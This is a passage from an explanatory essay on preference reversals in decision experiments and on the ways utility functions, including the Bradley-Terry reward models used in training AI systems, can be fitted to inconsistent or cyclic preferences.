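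In 1989, James Cox and Seth Epstein tested whether the random offers cause reversals by removing them. People stated a value for both bets, played the one they valued more, and sold the other for a flat fee, but they still reversed their preferences. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) describes the experiment.

### A sure sum between the two prices

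Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman also avoided random offers in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). In the sessions with real payoffs, they drew one pair of bets at random, and the participant had an even chance of playing the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher. A consistent person was therefore sure to play their favourite, while someone who had reversed had an even chance of playing either bet. This was true of both predicted and unpredicted reversals, so the payment rule gave nobody a reason to prefer one kind to the other, yet most reversals were still of the predicted kind.

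Tversky and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to separate intransitive preferences from faulty prices, which they did by adding a sure sum. Suppose someone chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but states a minimum selling price of $3.50 for the P bet and $5 for the $ bet. The experimenters had already picked a sure sum, say $3.85, that falls between these prices. They also ask the person to choose between $3.85 and each bet. If the person's prices match their choices, they will take the $ bet over $3.85, and $3.85 over the P bet. Together with their choice of the P bet over the $ bet, this makes a cycle.

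If the person takes $3.85 instead of the $ bet, they have accepted less than the $5 they called their minimum, so their price for the $ bet was too high to match their choices. If they take the P bet instead of $3.85, they have turned down more than the $3.50 they said they would accept, so their price for the P bet was too low. Tversky and colleagues found 620 reversals in which the sure sum lay between the two prices:

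| $3.85 or the $ bet? | $3.85 or the P bet? | Diagnosis | Share of the 620 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ bet | $3.85 | Intransitive choices | 10.0% |
| $3.85 | $3.85 | $ bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| $ bet | P bet | P bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| $3.85 | P bet | Both | 18.4% |

In 90% of these cases, the three choices are transitive and a utility function fits them. The person overpriced the $ bet in 84% of cases.

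Loomes and Pogrebna raise two objections. First, the payment rule depended only on which bet had the higher price. Someone who stated $50 and $100 would have earned the same as someone who stated $3.50 and $5, so the size of the prices is weak evidence that a bet was overpriced. Second, regret theory allows cycles only for some sure sums, so a preset sum can easily fail to produce one. In the three-ticket example, only a sum between £5.86 and £7.46 produces a cycle. The person would prefer either bet to £5, and would prefer £8 to either bet.

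The second objection would be weak on its own. Tversky and colleagues counted only cases in which the sure sum lay between the person's two stated prices, and if regret theory is true and those prices were the person's true valuations, all of those cases should be cycles. But the first objection gives a reason to doubt that the prices were true valuations, so the two objections are stronger together.

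Tversky and colleagues also studied delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but put a higher price on the later payment 75% of the time. Unlike the reversals that occur as a date approaches, these happened with both dates fixed, and only the method of asking changed. They again happened mainly because people overpriced the later payment. The options involved no gambling, so neither regret over an unlucky draw nor Allais-style attitudes to chance can fully explain reversals.

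### Weights that depend on the question

Tversky and colleagues explain reversals with scale compatibility, the idea that people give a feature more weight when it comes in the same units as the answer. The prize and the price are both sums of money, so people give the prize more weight when they name a price than when they choose. This should raise the price they put on the $ bet in particular, and also on a large payment that is years away.

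If this is right, there should be fewer reversals when the prizes aren't money. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky tested this in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice* (1990), with prizes such as dinner for two or a pass to the local cinemas. Reversals fell from 41% with money prizes to 24% with non-money prizes.

The contingent weighting model, which Tversky and Slovic had published with Shmuel Sattath in 1988, puts this idea into a formula. A bet with a chance p of winning an amount a gets the score p × a^α, and the exponent α depends on the task. The larger the exponent, the more the amount counts relative to the chance. Take a P bet with a 97% chance of $4 and a $ bet with a 31% chance of $16. The P bet scores higher if

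0.97 × 4^α > 0.31 × 16^α.

Dividing both sides by 0.31 × 4^α gives 3.13 > 4^α, which holds if α is below about 0.82. So a person's preference reverses if their exponent is below 0.82 when choosing and above 0.82 when pricing. For example, with an exponent of 0.7 for choices, the P bet scores 2.56 and the $ bet 2.16, so they pick the P bet. With 0.95 for prices, the P bet scores 3.62 and the $ bet 4.32, so they price the $ bet higher.

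Each exponent defines a utility function for money, and this person maximises expected utility within each task. They violate only procedure invariance, so no single utility function describes both sets of answers.

Two effects could make the exponents differ. Scale compatibility raises the exponent for pricing. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic also proposed a prominence effect, in which people give more weight to the feature they consider most important when choosing. For most people that feature is probably the chance of winning, which would lower the exponent for choosing.

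Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*, looked for these shifts of weight in people's eye movements. They analysed 24 people who chose twice between the bets in each of 50 pairs and also priced every bet. In the 40 pairs with matched average payoffs, people chose the P bet both times and priced the $ bet higher in 37% of cases. The opposite happened in less than 1%. The fitted exponents averaged 0.77 for choices and 1.03 for prices, so someone with these exponents would also reverse on the 97% and 31% bets above.

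While choosing, people looked at a bet's probability 4.3 times on average and at its amount 3.9 times. While pricing, they looked at the amount 6.7 times and the probability 6.1 times. The direction fits the model, but the differences are small. Putting a number at the top of the display had a larger effect, with 5.7 looks for the top number and 4.8 for the bottom one. The exponents also match the looking only loosely. An exponent of 1.03 means that people weighted amounts and probabilities almost equally when pricing, although they looked at amounts more. And people may look longer at a number because it already matters more to them. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether looking has any influence by making people look equally at both numbers and counting the reversals that remain.

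Changing the units of the answer is a more direct test of scale compatibility. Collins and James asked 60 people to value bets in two ways. In the usual task, a participant owned a bet and named a selling price. In the other, the participant owned some cash and named the lowest chance of winning a fixed prize for which they would trade the cash. For example, they might hold $8 and name a chance of winning $12, then hold $10 and name a chance of winning $40. They matched the second bet with more cash, so it should be worth more to them. If they later chose the first bet over the second, they made a predicted reversal. People made predicted reversals 45% of the time when they stated values in money and 17% when they stated them as chances.

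This fits scale compatibility, but answers given as chances were not better than answers given in money. When two bets had the same prize but different chances of winning, people gave the worse bet the higher value more often when they answered in chances. Collins and James conclude that a method can reduce reversals just by resembling choice more closely, without making people any more rational.

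### Values inferred from choices

Loomes and Pogrebna tried to avoid the weaknesses they had found in the 1990 design. In their second experiment, 184 people at the University of Warwick considered a P bet with an 80% chance of £12 and a $ bet with a 25% chance of £50. Each person chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose four times between each bet and each of eight sure sums, from £4 to £11. The choices involving sure sums imply a value for each bet. If someone always takes the P bet over £7 or less, and never over £8 or more, it must be worth about £7.50 to them.

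In between, the same people stated a value for each bet four times, using a slider that always started at zero. The instructions didn't mention buying or selling. The random-offer procedure gave people an incentive to state accurate amounts, not just to rank the bets correctly. Loomes and Pogrebna used the median of each person's four answers, so an occasional mistake would have had little effect.

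| | Values inferred from choices | Values stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly chose the P bet, valued the $ bet higher | 12 people | 117 people |
| Mostly chose the $ bet, valued the P bet higher | 1 person | 1 person |
| Average value of the $ bet | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average value of the P bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |

When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from choices, only 13 of the 184 people reversed. For the great majority, a single ranking fits all their choices, including those between bets and money. When people stated values directly, 118 of them reversed, all but one in the classic direction.

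Of these, 85 made what Loomes and Pogrebna call strong reversals. They chose the P bet on all eight occasions, yet valued the $ bet at more than £12, the most the P bet can pay. Regret theory allows ordinary reversals but not these. Someone who prefers the P bet to the $ bet, and the $ bet to £12, has ranked a chance of winning £12 above a certain £12.

The stated values were not careless either, because people who gave a high value for this $ bet tended to give a high value for a similar one (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means both bets rank people in the same order). But the values they stated for the $ bet were only weakly related to the values inferred from their choices (0.17). People seem to have a stable way of pricing bets that has little to do with how they choose between them.

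This result is hard to reconcile with explanations in which people price a bet by imagining a series of choices. In one such model, by Joseph Johnson and Jerome Busemeyer, a person starts from a sum halfway between the bet's payoffs, here £25 for the $ bet and £6 for the P bet. They ask themselves whether they would prefer that sum or the bet, and adjust the sum until they can't tell which they prefer. They tend to stop too soon, so they price the $ bet too high. If the model is right, people whose choices favour the $ bet most should also give it the highest prices, and the correlation should be much stronger than 0.17.

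Because Loomes and Pogrebna used random offers, their experiment alone can't rule out the explanation that violations of the independence axiom cause reversals. The 1990 experiment rules it out more convincingly but gives weaker evidence about the size of the prices. Together, the two experiments make it unlikely that intransitive preferences or violations of independence cause most reversals.

### Noise

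Random mistakes remain a possible explanation, as they were for Grether and Plott's results. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) point out that people may make more mistakes in one task than in the other. If errors are equally likely in both directions, someone who truly prefers the P bet will favour it more than half the time in both tasks, but the rate could be 55% when choosing and 95% when pricing. In a group of people with different tastes, the share who favour the P bet can therefore differ between the tasks by up to 50 percentage points, even if everyone has one stable ranking.

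O'Donoghue and colleagues applied this reasoning to 323 earlier experiments and 424 newer ones. People usually favoured the safer option more when choosing between options than when valuing them, as in the classic reversals. But even under the strictest assumptions about noise, 80% to 90% of the experiments were statistically compatible with stable preferences.

The gap between choices and valuations in Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment is too large to be compatible with stable preferences, even under the most permissive assumptions. People chose the P bet 80% of the time, but only 25 of the 184 (14%) stated a higher value for it, a gap of 66 points. Most experiments produce smaller gaps that are compatible with stable preferences, but this is weak evidence that preferences are stable, because the test rules out so little.

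The newer experiments allow a stronger test because they recorded choices and valuations from the same people. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted these data into 84 groups and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of them. Their test assumes that tastes and errors follow bell curves, however, and that assumption could be what fails. People were more cautious when choosing in about half of the groups and more cautious when valuing in the rest. The classic pattern appeared when people compared a sure sum with a lottery that had two possible outcomes. With three possible outcomes, the pattern tended to be the opposite.

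Collins and James tested a more specific noise model by Pavlo Blavatskyy, in which people have a fixed utility function and make random errors, but never choose an option that is plainly worse. These are the shares of reversals they observed, with the model's predictions in brackets:

| Values stated as | Predicted reversals | Unpredicted reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 45% (21%) | 3% (20%) |
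| Chances | 17% (23%) | 10% (10%) |

The model comes fairly close when people answer in chances. When they answer in money, it implies about as many reversals in one direction as in the other, but nearly all the actual reversals went in the same direction. Noise may account for most of the reversals that remain once people stop answering in money, but something else must raise the prices people give in money.

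Kenneth MacCrimmon and Maxwell Smith suggested a related explanation in 1986, that people are unsure what a bet is worth and the $ bet leaves more room for error. Nobody can sensibly value an 80% chance of £12 at more than £12, but an unsure person could put almost any price up to £50 on the $ bet without making an obvious mistake. When people instead state each bet's value as a chance of winning some much larger prize, the P bet leaves more room for error. Its value could be any chance up to 80%, while the $ bet's value can't sensibly exceed 25%. Reversals should then run the other way, and they did in a 2007 experiment by David Butler and Loomes. When people stated values in money, 50% made the usual reversal and 1% made the opposite one. When they stated values as chances, 5% made the usual reversal and 18% the opposite one.

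### Hard trade-offs

*Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2024, revised October 2026) gives a more exact account of why some options are harder to value than others. In its model, people have a fixed utility function but only an imprecise sense of which of two options is better. A comparison is easy when one option is much better than the other, and hard when the options differ in many ways that partly cancel out. Ease equals the difference in value divided by the dissimilarity of the options. It reaches its maximum of 1 when one option is at least as good as the other in every respect.

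Suppose someone compares each of two bets with a sure $4. The P bet offers a 94% chance of $4.75 and the $ bet a 19% chance of $23.50, so both pay about $4.47 on average. If we take money at face value, each bet is worth 47 cents more than the sure $4. For a bet with a chance p of winning a, the dissimilarity from a smaller sure sum c is p × (a − c) + (1 − p) × c, which is $0.95 for the P bet and $6.95 for the $ bet. Dividing the 47 cents by the dissimilarity gives an ease of comparison of about 0.49 for the P bet but only 0.07 for the $ bet.

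When people choose between two options, they err more often if the comparison is hard, but they still pick the better option more than half the time. To price a bet, however, they have to place it on a scale of possible prices, and someone who can't tell where it belongs will tend to put it near the middle. If the scale runs from zero to the bet's prize, the middle is $11.75 for the $ bet, far above its average payoff, so people price the $ bet too high. The P bet is nearly a sure thing, so people can place it easily, and its price shifts little toward the middle. This produces a classic reversal, even though the person has the same utility function throughout.

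The model also predicts when reversals should disappear. If people value bets as chances of winning a large prize, the $ bet becomes the easy one to value, because it already has that form. Shubatt and Yang reproduced the classic reversals in lotteries and in delayed payments. The overall difference between choices and valuations vanished when people valued lotteries as chances and payments as delays. The delay result is more impressive, because the model predicted it before anyone had tested it. In their separate experiments on choices, people contradicted themselves on repeated problems 15 percentage points more often when the trade-offs were hardest than when they were easiest.

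### Where the accounts conflict

Scale compatibility also predicts fewer reversals when the units change, so the experiments with chances and delays don't distinguish it from hard trade-offs. A later experiment in *Valuations Under Tradeoff Complexity* (Shubatt and Yang, 2026) does distinguish them. In it, 252 people used four methods to value pairs of lotteries with equal average payoffs. They answered with a sum of money in two of the methods and with a chance in the other two. The table shows which lottery most people valued more highly.

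| How people stated the value | $3 at 20% or $30 at 2% | $27 at 20% or $30 at 18% |
|---|---|---|
| As a sum won with a 20% chance | $30 at 2% | $27 at 20% |
| As a sum won with a 50% chance | $30 at 2% | $30 at 18% |
| As a chance of winning $30 | $3 at 20% | $30 at 18% |
| As a chance of winning $40 | $3 at 20% | $27 at 20% |

If answering in money makes people weigh prizes more, they should favour the lottery with the $30 prize more under both money methods than under the methods where they answer with a probability. The first and third methods produced the opposite result for the pair in the last column.

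The pull towards the middle explains this better. When people value a gamble by naming an equally good sum won with a 20% chance, a 20% chance of $27 is obviously worth $27, so Shubatt and Yang took such answers for granted and didn't ask for them. The 18% chance of $30 is worth about the same, which is near the top of the scale, so the pull lowers its stated value. The 2% chance of $30 belongs near the bottom, so the pull raises its stated value.

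These results also count against explanations that rely only on unbiased errors. Wherever two methods gave different majority rankings, at least half of the people contradicted themselves, mostly in the same direction as the group. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that one could instead drop the assumption that people have the same preferences under every method.

The accounts also disagree about the P bet. Tversky and colleagues found that people underpriced it in about a quarter of reversals, and a pull towards the middle of its own payoffs should also make people underprice it. But in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, two thirds of people stated a higher value for it than their choices implied. A pull towards the middle can produce that only if people took the middle to be above about £8, and the midpoint between nothing and £12 is £6.

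The contingent weighting model has trouble fitting the same data. If we read its scores as prices, an average of £18.32 for the $ bet requires an exponent of about 1.10, while £8.87 for the P bet requires about 0.97. But the exponent is supposed to depend on the task, not the bet. Averages can hide differences between people, so this doesn't refute the model, but one exponent for all pricing is probably too simple.

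Explaining reversals by attention has a similar problem. Eric Johnson, John Payne and James Bettman found in 1988 that people reversed more often when the chances appeared as awkward fractions such as 399/456. Kim and colleagues note that people spent a larger share of their time on the probabilities when these were hard to read, and that those who spent more time on them also reversed more. If people reversed simply because they neglected the probabilities while pricing, spending more time on them should have reduced reversals. The finding is less surprising if people reverse because they can't easily work out what the probabilities are worth in money.

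## Whether a utility function can be fitted to inconsistent preferences

No single utility function can rank the P bet above the $ bet and also rank the $ bet above the P bet. Researchers who want to model someone whose preferences reverse can describe the options more finely, so that the two answers are about different options; treat some answers as errors; find the ranking that fits best and measure how badly it fits; or give the person more than one utility function. The claim that a utility function "can model" inconsistent preferences might mean any of these, and some of these are much less useful than others.

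### Describing the options more finely

Suppose someone chooses the P bet but prices the $ bet higher. We can split each bet into two options, depending on what the person is doing with it:

| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| P bet, when choosing | 1 |
| $ bet, when choosing | 0 |
| P bet, when pricing | 0 |
| $ bet, when pricing | 1 |

This function fits both answers, and the same method works for any set of answers. If no option appears in more than one question, no two answers can contradict each other. Cycles disappear in the same way once we treat "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" as different options.

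If the person had given the opposite answers, the function would have fitted just as well with the ones and zeros swapped, so we learn nothing about the person from the fit. The function also can't predict answers to new questions, because they involve new options, which have no utilities yet. A travel assistant could use such a function only to look up how the traveller answered past questions.

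Describing the options more finely is sometimes right, though. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) discusses a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No ranking of steak and chicken fits both orders. But a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a good steak, so the diner has learned something about the steak from the menu. The paper also mentions a tea-party guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake, perhaps to avoid looking greedy, and restaurant customers who order the second-cheapest wine, perhaps because they suspect the cheapest is undrinkable.

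In these cases the person plausibly cares about the extra detail, and including it leads to predictions that could turn out false. For example, the guest will take the largest slice when nobody is looking, and the diner will order steak from the short menu if a friend vouches for the kitchen. So we need a reason to split an option besides wanting to remove the inconsistency.

The reversals over CD players meet this standard, because people who saw both players learned something about sound distortion. Regret theory arguably meets it too, since it distinguishes winning nothing from winning nothing after turning down a sure £7, and it predicts which sure sums produce cycles. Reversals between choices and prices mostly don't meet it, because the person faces the same chances and prizes whichever question the experimenter asks. Enjoying a haggle would be a real difference, but people still reversed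 when experimenters removed all mention of selling.

### A fixed utility function with errors

A random utility model keeps the options as they are and assumes that the person has a fixed utility function but chooses with random error. AI developers mostly use the version that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person picks A over B is

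P(A over B) = e^u(A) ÷ (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

The probability that a person picks A over B depends only on the difference in their utilities. If the utilities are equal, the person picks A half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, the person picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95% of the time. To fit the model, a statistician looks for the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the standard way to train a reward model, which scores an AI's outputs by how much people are predicted to like them.

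The model keeps a single ranking and uses the inconsistency to estimate how far apart options are in value, since people waver more between options that are close. But its utilities measure how reliably someone picks the better option, and they may not agree with von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which measure the risks someone will take to get it.

Unlike the table of ones and zeros, the Bradley-Terry model makes predictions that can be wrong. If someone picks A over B 70% of the time, the odds are 7 to 3. If they also pick B over C 70% of the time, the model multiplies the odds and predicts that they will pick A over C with odds of 49 to 9, or about 84% of the time.

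Now suppose that C beats A 70% of the time instead, and that the person has answered each of the three questions 100 times. Each option wins 70 times against one rival and 30 times against the other, for a total of 100 wins out of 200. At the best fit, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Equal utilities achieve this, so the fitted model predicts 50% for every pair. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) points out that no single score can produce a cycle in which every option beats the next more than half the time.

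The three equal utilities don't distinguish this person from someone who answers by tossing a coin, but the 300 answers do. They are about 50 billion times more probable if each pair has its own 70% rate than if every answer is a coin toss. So a designer will notice the problem by checking how well the utilities fit the answers.

A less symmetrical cycle is worse, because the model then makes a definite prediction that is wrong. If C beats A only 60% of the time, A has 110 wins, B has 100 and C has 90. The best fit ranks A first and C last, and predicts that the person will pick A over C 57% of the time, when they actually pick C 60% of the time.

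A group of people who are each consistent can produce a cycle, but not one with three majorities of 70%. As the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century, if three people rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. But any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so in any group of people with such rankings the three percentages add up to at most 200, and here they add up to 210.

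Even without a cycle, pairwise comparisons may not show what preferences the members of a group hold. If half of a group ranks the options ABC and half CBA, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them BAC and half CAB, or if everyone is indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a general result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise answers from people with different tastes cannot identify the mix of tastes. Identifying it requires asking people to rank at least three options at once. In this example, their rankings would show whether A or B tends to come in the middle.

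*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent a group's preferences only if they contain no Condorcet cycle, and that, under mild assumptions, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of possible responses grows. But a cycle between three nearly equal responses out of a thousand would do little harm, so we need to know how large the cycles are as well as whether any exist.

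Preference reversals are a different problem for error models, because the errors mostly go one way. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that models of noisy choice leave out systematic deviations such as framing effects. We could allow for more errors in pricing than in choosing by multiplying the utility difference in the Bradley-Terry formula by a smaller positive number for prices. This could lower a person's probability of favouring the P bet from 83% to 60% or 51%, but never below 50%. So the model can't describe someone who usually favours the P bet when choosing and the $ bet when pricing.

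### Counting contradictions

We can drop the theory of errors and look for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. In the 70% cycle, the ranking ABC contradicts 30 answers about A and B, 30 about B and C, and 70 about C and A, for a total of 130 out of 300. BCA and CAB also contradict 130 each, while the other three rankings contradict 170 each. The method therefore rules out half of the possible rankings, but the three that tie for fewest contradictions each put a different option first.

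If a person chooses the P bet once and prices the $ bet higher once, either ranking of the two bets contradicts one answer, so counting contradictions can't decide between them. Finding the ranking with the fewest contradictions is also hard for long lists. Ten options already have 3.6 million possible rankings, and no known fast method always finds the best one.

A count also treats slight and serious contradictions alike. Economists who study shopping often use an index that Sydney Afriat proposed in 1973, which takes money into account. This example is adapted from Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*:

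| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Bought for £10 | Cost of the other visit's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit 1 | 50p | £1 | 4 apples and 8 pears | £5 |
| Visit 2 | £1 | 50p | 10 apples | £8 |

On the first visit, the shopper could have bought the ten apples for £5, so she seems to prefer the mixed basket. On the second, she could have bought the mixed basket for £8, so she seems to prefer the apples. Afriat proposed counting a rejected basket as evidence only if it was cheaper than the chosen one by some margin. With a margin of just over 20%, the second visit no longer counts as evidence that she prefers the apples, and the contradiction disappears. The shopper's index is therefore 0.8, compared with 1 for a perfectly consistent shopper.

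Many studies interpret a score of 0.8 as meaning that a person wastes 20% of their income. Echenique objects that waste means the person could have got the same benefit for less money, and we can't measure this shopper's benefit because no utility function fits her purchases. She could have bought the same goods for £13 instead of £20, a saving of 35%, by buying the apples on the first visit and the mixed basket on the second.

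Polisson and Quah (2024) defend a narrower interpretation in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. Under at least one utility function, the shopper could not have saved much more than 20% on any visit while reaching the same utility. Under every well-behaved function, though, she could have saved almost 20% on at least one visit. Echenique had endorsed this wording in an earlier version of their note. This interpretation concerns the worst visit under the most favourable function, so we can infer little from it about how she usually shops.

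In another of Echenique's examples, Alice and Bob each have two sets of tastes. With one set, they spend 90% of their budget on the first of two goods, and with the other, they spend 90% on the second. Alice shops with the same tastes in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. At the prices in the example, both score 0.8, although Alice is much more stable. We can distinguish them by counting the purchases we have to discard to make the rest consistent, which is one of the ten for Alice and five for Bob.

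### Separating the ranking from the cycles

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, divide comparisons into a part that a ranking explains and a part that only cycles explain. Suppose someone rates film A 5 points better than film B, B 4 points better than C, and A only 3 points better than C. If each film had a fixed score, A would be 9 points better than C. The discrepancy is 6 points, and the method spreads it equally over the three comparisons:

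| Comparison | Stated difference | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| B over C | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| C over A | −3 | −5 | 2 |

Scores of 5 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C match the ranking part exactly. The cyclic part is the same size at every step around the cycle, so no scores could explain any of it. The sum of squares is 38 for the ranking part and 12 for the cyclic part, so by this measure the ranking part accounts for 76% of the person's stated preferences.

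If we apply this to the 70% cycle, using the log odds as the differences, the ranking part is zero and the differences are entirely cyclic. This is why the Bradley-Terry model gave the three options equal utilities. The calculation is an ordinary least-squares regression, which a computer can solve quickly even for long lists, unlike the search for the fewest contradictions.

The split can also show where a ranking is reliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine a group of gourmets who disagree about the order of hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, and about the order of caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The cycles are then local, and the ranking is reliable for foods far apart on the list. Jiang and colleagues also stress that cycles needn't be mistakes, since even one person can produce them by judging options on several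 criteria.

The size of the cyclic part depends on how we turn answers into numbers. Someone who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly might pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70%, and A over C 84%. If we convert these percentages to log odds, the answers have no cyclic part. If we use percentage points above 50 instead, the differences are 20, 20 and 34. The first two add up to 40 rather than 34, so an ordinary error model looks slightly cyclic. Koriyama and Liang use a related measure, the largest discrepancy that remains after fitting the best scores, and find that it also depends on the scale.

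Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use the split to predict which of two AI responses people prefer. Their model gives each response a score, as Bradley-Terry does, and adds a cyclic term for each pair. It improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test, by 1.23% when used with a small language model, Gemma-2B-it. This is weak evidence that cycles are important in people's judgements of AI responses, because the gain is small and the model did particularly well on questions with several equally good answers, where the difficulty is ties rather than cycles.

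### Using several utility functions

Kalai and colleagues allow a person to have several rankings, and count a choice as explained if the option is best according to at least one of them. They describe someone who acts as morally as possible until it hurts too much, and then does what is best for himself. He gives £50 to charity when his options are £0 and £50. If he can also give £500, that becomes the most moral choice, but it is too much for him, so he gives nothing. No single ranking fits both choices, because adding the £500 option switched him from £50 to £0. Two rankings can explain them, since £50 is the best of the first options by generosity and £0 is the best of the second by cost to himself.

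With N − 1 rankings, though, we can explain any pattern of choices among N options. Take any option that the person doesn't pick from the full list, and call it the reserve. For each other option, write a ranking that puts that option first and the reserve second. If the person picks anything but the reserve, the ranking that starts with their pick explains it. If they pick the reserve, at least one option must be missing from the list, and the ranking that starts with a missing option explains the choice, because the reserve comes next.

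Two rankings can explain any choices among three flats, so we learn nothing about someone by finding two that explain theirs. With twenty options, finding two that work would be a real discovery, because Kalai and colleagues' proof implies that fewer than 0.2% of all possible patterns of choice among twenty options can be explained with fewer than 19 rankings.

The number of rankings isn't a perfect guide to how good an explanation is. If someone always orders the second-cheapest wine, explaining her choices from a list of 64 bottles takes six rankings, even though there is a very simple explanation, that she distrusts the cheapest bottle. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of an explanation also depends on how simply we can describe when each ranking applies.

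Preference reversals can be modelled with two utility functions, one for choices and one for prices. The contingent weighting model does this with an exponent of 0.7 for choices and 0.95 for prices, and it predicts what a person will do with new bets. If we cut the $ bet's prize from $16 to $8, for example, both functions favour the P bet, with its 97% chance of $4, so the person should choose the P bet and also price it higher. But the model doesn't determine which of the original bets the person would rather have. If a friend wants to give them one as a present, the person is neither choosing nor pricing, so the model doesn't specify which function the friend should use.

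### Leaving some pairs unranked

A multi-utility representation also uses several functions, but it counts one option as better only if every function scores it higher. In the earlier comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty, suppose one function gives 1 point for each reader and 3 for each long life, while another gives 2 for each reader and 1 for each long life. The long lives win by 6 to 2 under the first function and the readers win by 4 to 2 under the second, so the two options are unranked. If a third person learns to read, both functions score this above two readers, but only the second scores it above two long lives, so those options are unranked too. A single function can't reproduce this pattern, because it would have to score the original options as tied, and adding the third reader would break the tie.

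For a finite set of options, any transitive preferences can be represented by a set of utility functions, however many pairs they leave unranked. One option is at least as good as another exactly when no function scores it lower. To construct the set, each option x is given a function that assigns 1 to everything at least as good as x and 0 to everything else. If y is at least as good as z, then y is also at least as good as everything that z is, so no function scores y lower than z. If y is not at least as good as z, the function for z assigns 1 to z and 0 to y. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, found that such representations need surprisingly weak conditions even for infinite sets of options, unless the number of functions has to be finite.

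Adding these functions together gives each option a score equal to the number of options it beats or ties, which is the counting method for constructing a single utility function. The scores preserve every preference the person has, but they also rank the pairs the person left unranked, and they don't show which pairs those were.

In *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) object to earlier work that looked for a single function to extend incomplete preferences. They prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem that drops completeness, keeps transitivity and independence, and slightly strengthens continuity. If preferences over gambles meet these conditions, there is a set of utility functions such that one gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. Von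 Neumann and Morgenstern suggested in 1944 that something like this was possible, but never worked it out.

We can treat the two functions of the person who reverses as a set of this kind. They rank the P bet and the $ bet differently, so the set leaves that pair unranked. Both rank a 97% chance of $5 above a 97% chance of $4, so that preference remains. The set keeps every comparison on which choices and prices agree, and an AI could act only on those. But the set doesn't predict that the person chose the P bet or that they priced the $ bet higher. It accurately describes their preferences only if they really have no ranking of the two bets.

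A multi-utility representation, which uses a set of utility functions, can't represent cyclic preferences. If every function ranks A above B and B above C, every function also ranks A above C, so none can rank C above A. *Partial representations of orderings* (2024) notes that only transitive preferences have a multi-utility representation.

To include cycles, we have to weaken the requirement that all the functions agree. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) group the functions into coalitions, and one option is at least as good as another if every function in some coalition ranks it at least as high. For example, three functions might rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, with any two of them forming a coalition. Two functions then put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, which gives a cycle. They show that preferences over gambles have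 a representation of this general form if they satisfy independence, even if they are neither complete nor transitive. However, a cycle represented this way still has no best option.

### Pooling choices and prices

In practice, a designer may fit one function to whatever answers are available, without recording which questions produced them. For one pair of bets in the experiment by Tversky and colleagues, 83% of people chose the P bet but only 26% priced it higher. Here is what happens if we mix the two kinds of answer in different proportions and fit the Bradley-Terry model to the result:

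| Answers in the data | Share favouring the P bet | Fitted utility of the P bet minus that of the $ bet |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 83% | 1.59 |
| Three choices to each price | 69% | 0.79 |
| Equal numbers | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| Three prices to each choice | 40% | −0.40 |
| Prices only | 26% | −1.05 |

With equal numbers of choices and prices, the share is (83 + 26) ÷ 2 = 54.5%, so the P bet ranks higher. With three prices to each choice, it is (83 + 3 × 26) ÷ 4, or about 40%, so the $ bet ranks higher. The $ bet ranks higher whenever choices make up less than about 42% of the answers. The people and their answers to each question are the same in every row, and only the mix of questions changes.

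Collecting more data doesn't help. With 10,000 independent answers in the three-to-one mix, the margin of error would be about one percentage point, and the designer would be very confident that people prefer the $ bet. Choosing the ranking with the fewest contradictions gives the same result, because that ranking also follows the majority of the pooled answers. Measuring the cyclic part wouldn't reveal the problem either. Two options can't form a cycle, so a ranking fits the average of the pooled answers about this pair perfectly.

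We also cannot treat the disagreement as noise around stable preferences. 83% of people chose the P bet and 26% priced it higher, a gap of 57 percentage points, which is above the 50-point limit that O'Donoghue and colleagues derived for stable preferences. At least 57% of people must have chosen the P bet without pricing it higher, so most of the conflict is within individuals rather than between people with different tastes.

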